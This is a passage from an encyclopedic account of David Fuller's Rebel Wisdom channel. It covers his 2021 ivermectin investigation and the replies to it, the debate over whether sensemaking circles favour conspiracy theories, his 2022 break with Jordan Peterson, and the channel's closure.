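The main investigation came out on 12 August 2021 as a film, an article by Fuller in *Areo* magazine and a much longer review of the evidence on the blogging site Medium. By then Fuller had sided against the podcast. Rebel Wisdom described the *Areo* article as "very critical" of much of Weinstein and Heying's recent output, but called Fuller a friend and admirer of much of their work. In a companion film, Fuller and Iona Italia, the editor of *Areo*, discussed how they had edited the piece and the ethics of criticising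 friends in public. They returned to the dispute in *Vaccine Hesitancy and the Ivermectin Controversy*, an episode of the podcast *Two for Tea*.

Fuller released the last film in the series alongside an interview with Eric Osgood, a doctor who had left Pierre Kory's Frontline Covid-19 Critical Care Alliance. Kory was the leading campaigner for ivermectin, and Osgood warned about how close the organisation had come to anti-vaccine activists. Osgood was a valuable witness because he had been an insider and had little to gain from leaving.

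The TOGETHER trial, a large randomised study in Brazil published in 2022, later supported the sceptics, finding that ivermectin did not keep Covid patients out of hospital. Fuller did not adopt the official position on everything, however. He hosted a debate between Deigin and Stuart Neil, a virologist at King's College London, on whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, a question that divided American intelligence agencies.

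The investigation made Fuller enemies. Scott McLachlan wrote a reply for *Where are the numbers?*, a newsletter by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, citing Fuller as an example of "unqualified 'journalists'" trying to discredit and silence researchers who challenged the official narrative. Fuller was a journalist and not a scientist, which is a good reason to check his reading of the studies. The charge of silencing is weaker, because he had given Lawrie a platform and YouTube, not Fuller, removed the film.

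### Sensemaking and conspiracy theories

A broader criticism, which came up on the podcast *Embrace the Void* in May 2022, is that people in sensemaking circles may be more open to conspiracy theories than others. Viewers' misuse of Schmachtenberger's first film gives this criticism some support. People who have learned to distrust journals, governments and newspapers still have to decide what to believe about vaccines, and they may turn to a biologist who hosts a podcast and speaks calmly.

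But Weinstein's critics, including Sam Harris, Deigin and Fuller, came from the same circles. Only a comparison with similar people outside these circles could show whether sensemaking made anyone more credulous or attracted people who were already suspicious.

Fuller discussed the subject with Damania in ZDoggMD's *Beyond The COVID Culture Wars* (1 July 2022). One of their themes was that conspiracy theories thrive in the gaps in the mainstream narrative. If officials and journalists avoid a reasonable question, such as whether the virus came from a laboratory, the people willing to discuss it gain credibility they may not deserve on other subjects. This helps to explain why audiences looked elsewhere, but it explains less well why experienced academics such as Weinstein and Heying filled the gaps so badly. Another of their topics is more relevant to that question, namely audience capture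 among people who work outside institutions, where an independent host has no editor to please or to stop a mistake.

### "What happened to Jordan Peterson?"

Fuller broke publicly with Peterson in July 2022. Twitter had suspended Peterson for "hateful conduct", and on 1 July he responded with an angry video about the "woke moralists" who had reported him. He followed it with a series of messages to Muslims, the Christian churches, chief executives and other groups.

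Within days, Fuller published an essay, *What Happened to Jordan Peterson?* (Fuller, 2022). He called it a tragedy for those who had valued Peterson's contribution that Peterson had become "more and more the caricature" drawn by the worst of his press coverage. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman quoted the passage on 10 July.

He developed the argument in an interview with Freddie Sayers that UnHerd published on 1 August. Fuller said the new videos "signalled a watershed moment". He had filmed a reflective Peterson who tried to mediate between left and right, and he found the current one "unrecognisable", a man who had taken a side and could no longer see past it. Peterson had made his name online with long, largely unedited lectures, but was now posting tightly edited monologues to camera. In 2018 Fuller had hoped that long online conversations would save public debate from the habits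 of television, but Peterson, his main example, had since moved towards those habits without a broadcaster requiring it.

The "watershed" needs some qualification. Damania's podcast episode, with its segment on "Jordan Peterson's tragic arc", came out on the same day as Peterson's angry video, so Fuller must have been worried about Peterson's direction before he saw the video. The July videos probably prompted him to publish a judgement he had already mostly reached.

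UnHerd printed no reply from Peterson with the interview. The side of Peterson that Fuller liked and a more combative side both seem to have been there in 2018, and by 2022 the combative one had taken over most of what he published. A defender could argue that Peterson had been a polemicist from the start, and that Fuller had noticed only the side he liked and was the one who changed. This is partly right, since Peterson first became famous through a political fight and was already combative about the Newman affair in 2018. Fuller's version is also more comfortable for a man who had made two admiring films, because it implies that the early critics were wrong at the time and became right only later. But the lectures were different from the monologues, and Fuller had acknowledged two years earlier that Peterson had a worse side.

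Shortly after the essay, Fuller recorded a conversation with Wilber about the paths that Peterson, Rubin and others had taken. Rebel Wisdom presented it as a follow-up to conversations they had recorded in 2019.

### The closure

By then Rebel Wisdom was winding down. In August the company was selling tickets for a final festival, "the Last Campfire", planned for 5 November in London. In the meantime it kept publishing, including *In Search of the Third Attractor*, two conversations with Schmachtenberger that together last four and a half hours (Rebel Wisdom, 2022). He argues that as technology grows more powerful, societies tend towards either chaotic breakdown or oppressive control, and he looks for a third possibility. About ten minutes of the discussion concern artificial intelligence.

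September's episodes were partly a critical look at the channel itself. In *How Social Media Warps Creators*, Fuller talked to Tristan Harris, a technology critic known for the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, about how audience feedback distorts the search for truth. In another episode, he asked two women, Schuyler Brown and Samantha Sweetwater, about Rebel Wisdom featuring many more men than women, which many viewers had noticed. The question came late, though he said that he and his colleagues had regularly wondered about it. At the end of the month, the company was still launching a short course with a coach, Steve March.

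Fuller discussed the decision to close on the podcast Other Life that September. The podcast introduced Rebel Wisdom as "now retired" and summarized his argument as saying that heterodoxy had exhausted itself now that "Peak Wokeness" had passed. Fuller and the host also asked whether Peterson and Eric Weinstein had "lost the plot", and what Covid had done to public intellectual life. Fuller did not give any of this as a reason for closing, but it suggests that he no longer believed in the movement his channel had grown alongside.

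According to The Daily Beast, Bari Weiss told the journalist Helen Lewis that the Intellectual Dark Web's following had perhaps even grown since Weiss's 2018 article. The Daily Beast called the brand tarnished but said it lived on under labels such as "heterodox" and "anti-establishment". Such growth is compatible with Fuller's argument, and audience capture would help to explain it, since commentators can run out of new ideas and still gain followers by repeating their popular ones.

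Lewis told Fuller's story on BBC Radio 4 in *Gazing into the Abyss* (2022), a 29-minute episode dated 26 December and the fifth of eight in *The New Gurus*. In its published description, Fuller wonders, four years on, "where did it all go wrong?" Cunliffe (2023) reviewed the series for the *New Statesman* in *Exposing the internet's false prophets* and described its subjects as modern prophets who offer tips and training courses, usually at a price. Fuller had been drawn in by such people, but he had also given several of them a platform and sold courses of his own.

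### After Rebel Wisdom

Beiner went on to write *The Bigger Picture*, a book about psychedelics, and lead Kainos, a storytelling and media studio, according to Manifest Nirvana's *Alexander Beiner*.

Fuller's own later work is harder to trace. Around 2022 he set up a personal newsletter, describing himself as a journalist, filmmaker and writer. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists only one post, titled "Coming soon", but he may well have gone on working elsewhere.
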